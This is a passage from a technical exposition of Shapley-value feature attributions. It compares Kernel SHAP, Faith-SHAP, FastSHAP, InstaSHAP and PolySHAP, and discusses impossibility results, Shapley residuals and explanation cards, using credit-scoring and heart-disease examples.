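The squares approximate part of the product. People's savings tend to be high when their incomes are unusually high and low when their incomes are unusually low, so the product tends to be positive in both cases.

At $x = (1, -0.7)$ this GAM attributes 1 to income and −0.98 to savings, and it predicts a score of 0.62. The actual score is −1.1. The Shapley values are 0 for income and −1.7 for savings, and adding them to the baseline of 0.6 gives the actual score exactly. The GAM cannot do this because it uses the same income curve for every applicant, including this one with low savings.

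A lender that wants a readable replacement for its black box should therefore fit a GAM to the population. The SHAP regression does not produce a replacement, because its coefficients only describe how hiding parts of a single row changes the prediction.

### Four objectives

Researchers have since changed the regression by adding interaction terms or by solving it for all applicants at once. Let $v_x$ be the value function for applicant $x$, shifted so that $v_x(\emptyset) = 0$. Each method below chooses its terms to minimise the squared error in approximating $v_x(S)$, and the first four use the Shapley weights. In the rows with an order $k$, the sum runs over nonempty sets $T$ of at most $k$ features.

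| Method | Approximation of $v_x(S)$ | Error measured over |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | $\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$ | Subsets, for one applicant |
| Faith-SHAP, order $k$ | $\sum_{T \subseteq S} \phi_T$ | Subsets, for one applicant |
| FastSHAP | $\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i(x)$ | Subsets and applicants |
| InstaSHAP, order $k$ | $\sum_{T \subseteq S} \phi_T(x_T)$ | Subsets and applicants |
| Ordinary GAM, order $k$ | $\sum_{T} \phi_T(x_T)$ | Applicants, with all features known |

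Faith-SHAP, which Che-Ping Tsai, Chih-Kuan Yeh and Pradeep Ravikumar introduced in 2023, assigns a number to each group of up to $k$ features and includes it in the sum only when the whole group is known. With $k = 2$, it fits the two-feature example perfectly, with 0.4 for income, −1.3 for savings and −0.8 for the pair.

Its answers differ from those of the other interaction indices when the model has interactions above order $k$. Suppose that four features affect a score only through one joint interaction worth 60 points. The order-2 explanations are:

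| Explanation | Each feature | Each pair | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 15 | none | 11,700 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0 | 10 | 3,900 |
| n-Shapley values | −15 | 20 | 2,100 |
| Faith-SHAP | −12 | 18 | 1,980 |

(The first row is the order-1 explanation, for comparison.) Faith-SHAP has the smallest error because Tsai and colleagues defined it to minimize that error. But no feature or pair has an effect of its own in this model, so for single features the best fit describes the model less accurately than the Shapley-Taylor index does. Minimizing the error in predicting $v(S)$ also finds the components of the Shapley-GAM only when the explanation's order is high enough.

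FastSHAP, published by Neil Jethani and colleagues in 2022, makes attributions faster to compute. Kernel SHAP solves a new regression for every applicant, whereas FastSHAP trains one neural network that takes an applicant's row and returns all $d$ attributions. The network can in principle return different numbers for every row, so minimising the average error over applicants amounts to solving each applicant's regression separately. A perfectly trained network would return the exact Shapley values. In practice, the network approximates them in a single evaluation.

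In InstaSHAP, Enouen and Liu further restrict the explainer so that the attribution for income can depend only on income, and a pair term only on the two features in the pair. This makes the explainer a GAM. They train it on rows with some features hidden, switching off every term that uses a hidden feature.

This masking also determines how the GAM divides effects among its terms. In ordinary training, a pair term can absorb part of a main effect without changing any prediction. In masked training, the income term sometimes has to predict the output alone, so the effect of knowing only income must go into that term. If a GAM of order $k$ can match the value function on every subset, its terms become the components of the Shapley-GAM. Dividing each term equally among its features and adding up each feature's shares then gives the Shapley values.

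Enouen and Liu use the observational value function, which they approximate with a separate model trained on partly hidden rows, so their method leads to the observational decomposition. Purification leads to Hooker's decomposition instead. When features are dependent, the two methods can give different main effects, as they do for the 16-point rule in the previous section.

### When the GAM cannot hold all the interactions

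InstaSHAP returns exact Shapley values only if the GAM can represent every component of the decomposition. Enouen and Liu do not state what it returns otherwise, but we can work this out in simple cases.

When the features are independent, the components of the decomposition are uncorrelated, and an interaction averages zero at every value of any one of its features. A function of income alone therefore cannot help predict the interaction of income and savings, so the best income term in a GAM of order 1 is the main effect $f_1$, whatever subsets the training uses. InstaSHAP thus returns only the main effects, without the shares of interactions that Shapley values include.

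With independent features and the score $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, an applicant at $(1, -1)$ scores −2 against an average of 0. The Shapley values are 0 and −2. InstaSHAP of order 1 gives 1 and −1, which add up to 0 instead of −2 because it drops the interaction rather than splitting it between the two features. Someone who wants to know the effect of a high income on the average applicant may prefer this answer, but it is not the Shapley value. Similarly, a GAM of order $k$ keeps the components up to order $k$ and loses each feature's share of the higher-order ones.

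With dependent features, the result also depends on how much weight training gives to complete rows. Take the additive score $x_1 + x_2$ from the previous section, with a correlation of 0.5. When only income is known, the expected score is $1.5x_1$, so a GAM of order 1 trained without any complete rows would learn $1.5x_1$ as its income term. When both features are known, the terms $x_1$ and $x_2$ fit perfectly, so a GAM required to match every complete row would learn $x_1$ instead. Neither term can equal the observational Shapley value for income, which also depends on savings.

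The Shapley weights in Enouen and Liu's formula are infinite for complete rows. A training program has to use a finite weight instead, and for an order-1 GAM the choice of weight affects the explanation. As complete rows receive more weight, the result approaches an ordinary GAM. In this example, the choice no longer affects the explanation at order 2, because a pair term can represent the overlap between income and savings. So a user of InstaSHAP may need pair terms to explain a model that has no interactions in its own formula.

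### The comparison with FastSHAP

Enouen and Liu first checked their method on the function $x_1 + x_1x_2$, whose decomposition is known, at eleven correlations between 0 and 1. They report that the learned terms agreed with the calculated components.

The comparison of InstaSHAP with FastSHAP used ten features in five correlated pairs. The function to explain was a sum of products of at most $k^*$ features, with random coefficients, scaled to have variance one. The correlation structure was simple enough to calculate the exact Shapley values, so the mean squared error of both methods could be measured as training progressed. InstaSHAP had the lower error throughout. The errors appear only in plots, for $k^* = 1$ and $k^* = 2$.

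The setting favours InstaSHAP because Enouen and Liu chose the function and the correlations so that its decomposition would have a low order. Dependence still raises the order somewhat. If $x_1$ and $x_3$ belong to different correlated pairs, the observational decomposition of $x_1x_3$ includes a component that depends on all four features in the two pairs. But the test does not include functions with the very high-order interactions that Bordt and von Luxburg found in a random forest. On such functions, FastSHAP could keep improving with a larger network and more training, while a low-order InstaSHAP could not remove the error caused by the interactions it omits. Enouen and Liu's tests on real data mostly compare predictive accuracy, so they do not show whether this happens in practice.

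### Fitting a polynomial to get better Shapley values

Interactions also cause trouble for someone who wants only the ordinary Shapley values. They scatter the data points around the additive function, and in a sample of subsets this scatter acts like noise. Fumagalli and colleagues reduce it by fitting a polynomial in the yes-or-no variables. At degree 2 the polynomial includes a term for every pair of features, at degree 3 also one for every triple, and so on. They then convert the fitted coefficients to Shapley values by equal division:

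$$\phi_i = a_i + \sum_{T \ni i,\ |T| \ge 2} \frac{a_T}{|T|},$$

where $a_T$ is the coefficient for the group $T$. They call the method PolySHAP. Kernel SHAP is the case of degree 1, and with all subsets in the regression, the coefficients at degree $k$ are those of Faith-SHAP. In the 60-point example, each feature has a coefficient of −12 and belongs to three pairs with coefficients of 18, so its Shapley value is $-12 + 27 = 15$, as it should be.

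The conversion gives the exact Shapley values whenever the regression uses all subsets, even if the polynomial leaves out important interactions. This is because least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every additive function the constraint allows. Fitting an additive function to the polynomial therefore gives the same result as fitting one to the original data, which is the Shapley values. The extra terms leave Kernel SHAP's target unchanged and can only bring the estimate closer to it when the sample is incomplete.

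A higher degree requires a larger regression. For twenty features, degree 2 needs 210 coefficients and degree 3 needs 1,350, and the sample must contain at least as many subsets. Fumagalli and colleagues also allow fitting only some of the interactions, such as half of all the triples, when too few subsets can be sampled to fit them all.

### Why sampling in pairs already gives the second degree

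Many implementations of Kernel SHAP sample in pairs, using each subset $S$ they draw together with its complement, the set of all features outside $S$. People had noticed that this improves the estimates considerably, but they could explain why only in special cases. In 2025, Michael Mayer and Mario Wüthrich showed that paired Kernel SHAP is exact when the value function has no interactions beyond pairs. Fumagalli and colleagues prove more generally that, for any value function, Kernel SHAP on a paired sample gives exactly the same Shapley estimates as fitting a degree-2 polynomial to that sample, if the sample is large enough to determine the polynomial.

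Their proof uses matrix algebra, but a symmetry argument gives the same result. We can write any function of subsets as the sum of an even part, which has the same value for $S$ and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign. Shapley values depend only on the odd part, because reversing the order in which we reveal the features turns each feature's gain under an even function into an equal loss, so its gains average to zero over all orders.

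In a paired sample, the product of an even function and an odd one cancels within each pair, so the regression fits the even and odd parts separately. Moving from degree 1 to degree 2 adds pair terms, which enlarge only the even part. If we code a known feature as $+1$ and an unknown one as $-1$, taking the complement flips every sign and leaves the product of any two values unchanged. The pair terms therefore do not affect the Shapley estimates, and Kernel SHAP can omit them.

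Fumagalli and colleagues also observed that degrees 3 and 4 give identical estimates in paired samples. They conjecture that every odd degree matches the next even one, but do not prove it. The symmetry argument appears to cover this case, since flipping the signs of four numbers also leaves their product unchanged. The argument requires that the sampling treat a set and its complement alike, and that the polynomial include all interactions up to its degree.

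### How much the higher degrees help

Fumagalli and colleagues tested PolySHAP on 15 explanation problems with 8 to 101 features, using 30 randomly selected cases. The tabular problems mostly used random forests, for which TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values. The others used image classifiers, with each image divided into 9 to 16 regions, and a language model that predicted the sentiment of short film-review excerpts. For the image and language models, they computed the exact values by evaluating every subset of features. Sample sizes ranged from one more than the number of features to 20,000 subsets, or to all subsets if there were fewer than 20,000.

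The table gives some of their mean squared errors in units of $10^{-8}$, each for one sample size. The problems' outputs have different scales, so errors are comparable only within the same problem.

| Problem | Sampling | Degree 1 (Kernel SHAP) | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, 8 features | Unpaired | 4,200 | 1,900 | 97 | 83 |
| | Paired | 550 | 550 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
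| Census income, 14 features | Unpaired | 130 | 7.6 | 0.91 | 2.3 |
| | Paired | 12 | 12 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Real estate, 15 features | Unpaired | 27,000 | 2,700 | 110 | 2.0 |
| | Paired | 5,200 | 5,200 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Film reviews, 14 features | Unpaired | 15,000 | 5,300 | 6,500 | 350,000 |
| | Paired | 10,000 | 10,000 | 7,500 | 7,500 |

Pairing reduced the error of Kernel SHAP in all four problems. But the theorem compares two methods on the same paired sample, and fitting a degree-2 polynomial to an unpaired sample can do better than either. For real estate and film reviews, this had about half the error of paired Kernel SHAP. This may be because each pair gives only one independent observation of the odd part, so pairing halves the effective sample size.

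The large gains came from degree 3. With paired sampling, degree 3 reduced the error by a factor of more than 100 for house prices and almost 2,000 for real estate. For film reviews it reduced the error by only a quarter, which suggests that the language model's interactions are less concentrated in small groups of words.

Higher degrees can also make the estimates worse. The unpaired degree-4 polynomial for film reviews had 1,470 coefficients, and its error was more than 20 times that of Kernel SHAP. On a health survey with 79 features, the error rose from 0.012 to 0.24 at degree 2. The polynomial had 3,160 coefficients and was fitted to only 3,174 subsets, so it could match nearly all the scatter in that sample and predicted other subsets badly.

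The strongest competitor, RegressionMSR, fits boosted trees to the sampled subsets and then corrects the result. With paired sampling, its error was about 11 times that of the degree-3 polynomial for house prices, but only a little over half the polynomial's error for film reviews. Fumagalli and colleagues note that RegressionMSR has an advantage on their tabular problems because the models being explained are also made of trees. For data with 60 or more features, they could include only a small share of the feature triples, and the improvement over Kernel SHAP was modest.

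## What can a Shapley explanation reveal about a model that is not additive?

Take two independent features, each equal to 1 or −1 with probability one half, like two fair coins. Consider two models of them, much like the earlier lenders who add or multiply income and savings:

$$f = x_1x_2, \qquad g = \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2).$$

The model $f$ is a pure interaction, and $g$ is a GAM. Both have an average output of 0. There are only four possible inputs, so we can list every prediction and every SHAP value:

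| Input | Prediction of $f$ | SHAP values of $f$ | Prediction of $g$ | SHAP values of $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | ½, ½ | 1 | ½, ½ |
| (1, −1) | −1 | −½, −½ | 0 | ½, −½ |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −½, −½ | 0 | −½, ½ |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | ½, ½ | −1 | −½, −½ |

The two models give the same prediction and the same explanation at (1, 1), but at (−1, −1) one predicts 1 and the other predicts −1. A second explanation, at (1, −1), distinguishes the models.

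The explanation at (1, 1) still rules out most models. Suppose an outsider knows the explanation, the prediction at (1, 1), and that all predictions lie between −1 and 1. The other three predictions are unknown. The SHAP values add up to 1, which is also the prediction at (1, 1), so the average prediction must be 0. The SHAP values are equal, so the predictions at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) must be equal too. The only models that fit are $f$, $g$ and weighted averages of the two.

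### Measuring what an explanation reveals

Günther and colleagues define a general measure of this narrowing. They start with a class $\mathcal F$ of models that the outsider considers possible, such as all decision trees of depth at most three. Seeing the prediction for one applicant leaves a smaller class, $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$, and seeing the explanation as well leaves $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$. An explanation that only repeats the prediction rules out no further models, even though it is faithful. Ruling out a few odd models also tells the outsider little, so they call an explanation informative only if $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ is less complex than $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$.

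Their measure of complexity, called Rademacher complexity, is how well a class of models can fit random noise. We draw $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the population and toss a coin to give each one a label $\sigma_i$ of 1 or −1. We then find the model in the class that agrees best with these labels, and average its agreement over all labels and samples:

$$R_n(\mathcal F) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma \sup_{h \in \mathcal F} \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i h(x_i).$$

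If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, a class that can fit any labels has complexity 1. A class with a single model has complexity 0, because random labels agree with a fixed model as often as they disagree. High complexity means that knowing the class does not help the outsider predict the model's output for other applicants.

In the coin example, let the sample consist of the three inputs other than (1, 1). An outsider who knows only the prediction at (1, 1) can fit any labels there, so the complexity on this sample is 1. After the explanation, some labels still have a perfect fit, but if all three labels are 1, every remaining model has an agreement of −1/3. Averaged over the eight possible labellings, the best agreement is 1/3. The explanation is therefore informative. (Other samples cannot undo the drop, because an explanation never adds models to the class.)

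Much of this drop comes from the average prediction. If the outsider knew only that the average was 0, the complexity on this sample would fall from 1 to 1/2. Also knowing how SHAP divides the credit between the features lowers it further, to 1/3.

Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for larger grids. They divide the input space into $k^d$ cells and consider all models that are constant on each cell. SHAP is informative for this class if the sample has at least $k^d - 1$ points. If the sample has one point in every cell except the applicant's, its labels and the applicant's prediction determine the whole model, and hence the average prediction. The SHAP values also reveal the average prediction, because they sum to the applicant's prediction minus the average (the efficiency property). Some labels would require a different average, so the SHAP values rule them out.

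The result can fail when features depend on each other. In one counterexample, the two features always have the same value, and the outsider already knows that the average prediction is 0. Whatever the model predicts for real inputs, we can choose its outputs for impossible inputs, where the two features differ, to produce the required interventional SHAP values. The explanation is therefore uninformative.

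### Trees of unlimited depth

The results are worse for a richer class. Let $\mathcal F$ contain all decision trees of any depth with outputs between −1 and 1, and suppose the features have a continuous distribution. By Proposition 12 of Günther and colleagues, the SHAP explanation of such a tree is uninformative for every applicant and every sample size.

The proof depends on which of the model's outputs the explanation uses. Apart from the average prediction, the value function uses only the outputs for rows that share an exact feature value with the applicant, such as exactly the same income. When features are continuous, a random sample of other applicants contains no such rows.

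Suppose $n$ other applicants have arbitrary labels, and we start from any tree that has the right prediction and SHAP values. We draw a small box around each of the $n$ applicants, avoiding all rows that share a value with the applicant whose score we are explaining. Inside each box, we change the tree's output to the applicant's label. This shifts the average prediction slightly, so we change the output somewhere else to restore it. The new tree has the same SHAP values and fits all $n$ labels, so the complexity is 1 with or without the explanation.

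(The proposition needs a small exception. If the SHAP values reveal that the average prediction is exactly 1, the highest possible value, the model must predict 1 for practically everyone, and the explanation is extremely informative.)

Adding interaction terms to the explanation would not help, because the construction leaves the applicant's entire value function unchanged. The applicant's n-Shapley values of every order and all $2^d$ Shapley-GAM components therefore stay the same too.

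Proposition 13 extends the result to GAMs whose component functions are trees of unlimited depth. This is consistent with the recovery theorem, because recovery needs the SHAP values of all applicants, and one explanation gives only a single point on each curve.

A deep tree can put a narrow spike in the income curve at any other applicant's income and make up for it with a small shift elsewhere. The explanation therefore does not limit how well the GAM can fit the other applicants' labels. (The published proof puts all the spikes into one curve, which can push the scores of some possible applicants outside the range from −1 to 1. Spreading each spike over all the curves repairs it.)

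More explanations give more points, but for such GAMs no finite number of explanations is informative. An outsider with a thousand explanations has a thousand points on the income curve and would naturally draw a smooth line through them. That line is correct only if the lender's curve has no spikes between the points, which the explanations do not guarantee.

SHAP becomes informative if the outsider knows that the tree has depth at most $K$ and the sample is large enough (Proposition 14). Such a tree has at most $2^K$ leaves. Günther and colleagues place labelled points close to the applicant so that fitting them uses every leaf. Because the tree then has no leaves left to vary its output farther away, they can choose labels that force its average prediction above 0. If the SHAP values show that the true average is 0 or lower, no tree within the depth limit that matches those values can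 fit the labels. If the true average is positive, the same argument works with the signs reversed.

As in the grid result, this proof uses only the sum of the SHAP values. It would also work if the lender disclosed its average score and no attributions. The proposition therefore does not show that how that sum is divided among the features gives the applicant any information.

### Whether a higher income would raise the score

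Most applicants have a more specific question than which model the lender uses. They may want to know whether a higher income would raise their score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats such questions as hypothesis tests, where a test is a rule that uses the attribution to choose between "rises" and "falls". The paper measures how often a test is right in the worst case among models where the score rises with income near the applicant, and in the worst case among models where it falls. A coin toss is right half the time in both cases, so its two rates add up to 1. The paper proves that no test using only the attribution can have rates that add up to more than 1.

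The theorem assumes that the attribution method satisfies efficiency and that, in an additive model, it gives each feature the attribution its component function would get on its own. Interventional SHAP meets both conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for observational SHAP but do not prove one.

The other two assumptions are that some background rows lie a little outside the neighbourhood the question is about, and that the model class is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

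An example shows why the theorem is true. Suppose that incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100 thousand dollars, and that two lenders score applicants on income alone. For incomes from 40 to 60, lender A's score is income minus 50, and lender B's is 50 minus income. At all other incomes, both scores are −12.5. Both lenders' scores average −10. An applicant who earns 50 has a score of 0 and a SHAP value of 10 with either lender. An increase in income to 55 would raise the applicant's score by 5 points with lender A and lower it by 5 points with lender B.

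In the proof, Bilodeau and colleagues similarly keep the curve fixed near the applicant and adjust it farther away until its average gives the required attribution. They can therefore combine any local behaviour with any attribution. Their counterexamples are sums of single-feature functions, so the theorem holds even for models without interactions. This is compatible with Enouen and Liu's positive result for such models, because Enouen and Liu let the person change the applicant's features and request new explanations.

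Some researchers have made inferences that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. But a feature can also have a Shapley value near zero because the model's output at the feature's current value is close to average, even if changing that value would change the output. In a linear model, for instance, an applicant with an average income has a Shapley value of zero for income, no matter how strongly income affects the output.

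The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages over models. They take the curves $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and compare the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ with the slope there. Under their conditions on the feature's distribution, the signs disagree for more than a quarter of the curves. (Their proof also assumes that the feature averages zero.)

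With $n = 2$, the sign is wrong for 29 to 31% of the curves, and always answering "falls" is wrong for 31%, so the sign is almost useless here. The size of the attribution is much more useful, because anyone who knows the form of the curve and the feature's distribution can solve for $a$ and get the slope exactly.

A similar problem affects their experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and explained 20 test examples per network. They determined the correct answers by varying one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in both directions. SHAP performed close to chance on nearly all the datasets. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data.

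But their test used the rule of raising a feature whenever its SHAP value exceeded a threshold, regardless of the feature's current value. In a linear model, people with below-average incomes get a negative SHAP value for income even when a higher income would help them. If incomes are distributed symmetrically, this rule does no better than chance on linear models, although dividing the SHAP value by the difference between the person's income and the average gives the exact slope. The experiments are good evidence against using the sign of a SHAP value as advice, but they do not show how much a more careful reader could learn from the value.

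Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. Suppose the model's output can change by at most one unit per unit of a feature, and we want to detect a change of 0.01 when the feature varies by up to 0.05. By their formula, five evaluations at random points detect the change with 92% probability and never produce a false alarm. For ten features at once, they estimate that about 20,000 evaluations raise the probability above 90%. The lender can make these queries, but an applicant who receives only a letter cannot.

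### Shapley residuals

In 2021, Elizabeth Kumar and three co-authors proposed the Shapley residual, which measures how much a Shapley value leaves out. Feature $i$ contributes $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ when the features in $S$ are already known. If this contribution is the same for every $S$, the Shapley value describes it completely. Kumar and her co-authors look for a second value function, $v_i$, that changes by the same amounts as $v$ when we reveal feature $i$ and stays constant when we reveal any other feature. Usually no function can do both, so they choose the one with the smallest squared error. If we set $v_i(\emptyset) = 0$, the value of $v_i$ with all features known is the Shapley value of $i$. The remaining errors are the residual.

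For the product $f$ at (1, 1), the first feature contributes 0 if we reveal it first and 1 if we reveal it second. The best-fitting $v_1$ rises by ¼ and ¾ in these cases. It also changes by ¼, up or down, when we reveal the second feature. The residual therefore has four entries of size ¼ and a length of ½. With two features, the length is always half the absolute value of the interaction. For the GAM $g$, both contributions are ½ and the residual is zero, so the residual can distinguish the two models at the input where their SHAP values are the same.

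This requires no assumption about the class of models or the choice of value function. The residual of feature $i$ is zero exactly when every interaction that contains $i$ is zero for this applicant. But the residual may be zero for one applicant and large for another. Suppose a lender's model multiplies income by savings, where each is measured as a deviation from its average and the two are independent. An applicant with an average income then has no residual. Under the observational value function, correlated features can also produce a residual in an additive model.

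The result for deep trees also applies to the residual, because the residual depends only on the applicant's value function, which the construction with small boxes leaves unchanged.

### Replies to the impossibility results

Proposition 14 partly supports the reply that nobody trains trees of unlimited depth, but only if the outsider knows the limit and the limit is low. An ensemble of 500 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to one tree whose depth can reach 3,000, and the proof would then need a sample of about $2^{3000}$ applicants. With any realistic sample, a tree that deep generally has enough leaves for the construction with small boxes to work again. Limiting the model's steepness does not help against the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues either, because the theorem needs only piecewise linear functions of limited steepness.

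Much stronger restrictions on the model do help. If the outsider knows that the score is linear and knows the average income, the SHAP value for income from one applicant whose income differs from the average reveals the slope. If the lender guarantees that a higher income never lowers the score, the applicant knows the direction of income's effect without an explanation. But attributions can be inadequate even for simple functions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives an impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and argues that failing on these is more surprising than failing on complex ones.

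Another objection is that the theorems give too much weight to strange models. Rademacher complexity averages over random labels, but for each set of labels it uses the best-fitting model in the class, even if that model has a spike at every sampled applicant. An outsider who considers such models unlikely can learn more than the theorems suggest. For example, the SHAP values of a deep tree, together with its prediction, reveal its average prediction exactly. This average describes the whole population and helps predict other applicants' scores unless the model is very irregular. The definition of Günther and colleagues does not count this information, because a sufficiently irregular tree with the same average can still fit any finite sample.

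They therefore go too far in concluding that "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from such explanations. They also doubt that current methods are suitable for the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act. Their worst case is more relevant to that right, since the lender chooses the model and may want to hide how it works. A developer checking their own model has less reason to worry about deliberately placed spikes.

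Günther and colleagues themselves suggest adding a guarantee of local stability. The lender would certify that the explanation changes by at most $\delta$ times the distance between any two inputs within a radius $r$ of the applicant. They prove that this can make gradient explanations informative, but do not state a result for SHAP. For SHAP, a similar conclusion follows from efficiency, because the score must change slowly if the SHAP values do:

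$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le \sqrt d\,\delta\,\|x - y\|.$$

This rules out spikes near the applicant, so the explanation becomes informative even for trees of unlimited depth. The lender could achieve the same by certifying that the score is stable, without providing any attributions. Either way, someone would have to check that the guarantee is true.

The applicant also cannot learn from stability whether to raise or lower a feature. Lenders A and B from the earlier example can both truthfully certify that the SHAP value changes by at most one point per thousand dollars for incomes between $40,000 and $60,000. An applicant who earns $50,000 would get the same prediction, SHAP value and guarantee from both, although a raise would help with one lender and hurt with the other.

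## How can one tell whether a black box is close to an additive model?

A single SHAP explanation can be the same for a pure interaction and a GAM, as in the example with two coins. A lender with its own black box, or an auditor who may query the model freely, can learn much more by explaining the scores of many applicants. They can look at how the SHAP values vary between applicants, estimate the interactions directly, or train a GAM and compare it with the black box.

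### The converse of recovery

Analysts often plot a feature's SHAP values against the feature itself, with one point per applicant. If the model is a GAM, the points for each feature lie on a curve. The converse follows from efficiency:

$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)] + \phi_1(x) + \dots + \phi_d(x).$$

If each feature's SHAP value depends only on that feature, the model is a GAM, because its output is the sum of the SHAP values plus a constant. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) states this converse alongside the recovery theorem. Together, the two results mean that a model is additive exactly when each feature's interventional SHAP value is the same for all inputs that share that feature's value.

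The converse also holds for observational SHAP, which satisfies efficiency, so a model is additive if its observational SHAP values show no scatter. But an additive model can still produce scatter. For example, the observational SHAP values of $x_1 + x_2$ scatter whenever the two features are correlated.

Suppose an auditor plots each feature's SHAP values against the feature's own values, and only the points for income fall on a clean curve. If the plot covers all combinations of feature values and the SHAP values are interventional, income must have an additive effect. If income interacted with other features, its SHAP value would contain a share of each of those interactions, and the points would scatter. The shares could not all cancel, because the interaction involving the most features cannot be rewritten as a sum of functions that each leave out one of its features.

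### How much scatter is too much

Real black boxes almost always produce some scatter. To measure it for feature $j$, we take the variance of its SHAP value among applicants with the same value of the feature, average this over the population, and take the square root:

$$s_j = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(\phi_j(X) \mid X_j)\bigr]}.$$

We can build a GAM from the SHAP values by averaging out the scatter. Let $g_j(x_j)$ be the mean SHAP value of feature $j$ among applicants who share the value $x_j$, and let $g$ be the average prediction plus the sum of these curves. By efficiency,

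$$f(x) - g(x) = \sum_{j=1}^d \bigl(\phi_j(x) - g_j(x_j)\bigr).$$

Each term on the right has a root-mean-square size of $s_j$, and the root-mean-square size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes. Therefore

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - g(X))^2\bigr]} \le s_1 + \dots + s_d.$$

The left-hand side is the distance between the black box and the GAM. Theorem 6 of Günther and colleagues gives the same result in squared form. If every $s_j^2$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the mean squared error of $g$ is at most $d^2\varepsilon$. They state it for a local region around one person, but the argument works for any population.

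The product $f = x_1x_2$ attains the bound when the features are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both SHAP values are $\tfrac12x_1x_2$. Among applicants with $x_1 = 1$, half have a SHAP value of ½ for the first feature and half have −½, so the mean is 0 and the scatter is ½. The same is true for $x_1 = -1$ and for the second feature. The curves are therefore flat and $g$ is always 0. The distance between $f$ and $g$ is 1, which equals the sum of the two scatters.

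The product of twenty such features also attains the bound. Each SHAP value is 0.05 or −0.05, so the scatter is only 0.05 per feature, which an analyst could easily overlook in a plot where other effects are ten times as large. Yet the scatters add up to 1, and the product is as far from additive as $x_1x_2$ is. Small scatter in every plot is therefore evidence that a model is close to additive only if the scatter is small compared with the variation of the predictions divided by the number of features.

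For other models, the bound is larger than the actual distance. If twenty features form ten separate pairs and the model adds up the ten products, each feature has a scatter of ½ and the bound is 10. The actual distance is $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2, because the ten interactions are independent and partly offset each other. When features are independent and the model has no interactions beyond pairs, the squared distance is exactly $2(s_1^2 + \dots + s_d^2)$, because a pair interaction with variance $V$ adds $V/4$ to the squared scatter of each of its two features.

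The proof of the bound uses only the fact that the attributions add up to the prediction. The bound therefore also holds for Kernel SHAP estimates, which satisfy this constraint exactly. Sampling error adds scatter to the estimates, so it can weaken the bound but cannot make it false.

In practice, the curves are more useful than the bound. Günther and colleagues suggest estimating the curves by regressing each feature's SHAP values on that feature, and using the resulting error to measure how far the model is from additive. An analyst can then add up the curves' values for applicants left out of the regression and compare the totals with the black box's predictions.

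### Scatter in a model that is nearly additive

Theorem 10 of Günther and colleagues goes in the other direction. If some GAM $g$ differs from $f$ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every input, including the unrealistic ones that interventional SHAP uses, then the value functions of the two models differ by at most $\varepsilon$. A feature's contribution is a difference of two values, so it differs between the models by at most $2\varepsilon$, and so do the SHAP values, which are averages of these contributions. The SHAP values of $g$ lie exactly on its curves, so the SHAP values of $f$ lie within $2\varepsilon$ of them, and the average variance $s_j^2$ is at most $4\varepsilon^2$.

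This bound is loose. Every additive function differs from $x_1x_2$ by at least 1 on at least one of the four inputs, so the theorem's bound on the average variance is 4, while the actual value is ¼. If the features are independent, we can replace $4\varepsilon^2$ by $\varepsilon^2/4$. This is because an interaction of variance $V$ among $m \geq 2$ features contributes $V/m^2$, which is at most $V/4$, to the squared scatter of each feature, and the variances of all the interactions add up to the squared distance from the nearest GAM.

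With dependent features, the condition on unrealistic inputs is essential. Suppose that two features always have the same value, 1 or −1, and a third is an independent fair coin with the same two values. The model

$$f = 10\,x_3(x_1 - x_2)$$

predicts 0 for every real applicant, as a GAM with flat curves would. But interventional SHAP gives $5x_1x_3$ to the first feature and $-5x_1x_3$ to the second, so both plots scatter between −5 and 5. Low scatter in every plot guarantees that a model is nearly additive for real applicants, but high scatter may come from inputs that never occur.

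### Explanation cards

Few people who receive a SHAP explanation could run these checks, so Günther and colleagues propose that the provider run them and attach the results as an "explanation card". In their main example, a doctor uses a model to predict a patient's risk of heart disease. The doctor sees a plot in which the SHAP value for age rises with age, and is likely to conclude that the patient would have a higher predicted risk if he were older.

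That conclusion can be wrong if the plot shows only similar people, even when the points lie on a clean curve. Suppose a model's output is $3x_1 - 2x_1x_2$, where the features are independent and average zero, and the plot shows only people with $x_2 = 2$. The SHAP value of the first feature is $3x_1 - x_1x_2$, which equals $x_1$ for these people, so the plot shows a rising line. But their output is $3x_1 - 4x_1 = -x_1$, which falls as $x_1$ rises. The difference comes from the SHAP value of the second feature, which is $-2x_1$ for these people and so also changes with the first feature.

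The heart-disease card contains the prediction, the patient's SHAP values and a description of a local region. Günther and colleagues define this region as the smallest box around the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. For each feature, the card plots the neighbours' SHAP values with a regression line and two dotted lines that form an envelope.

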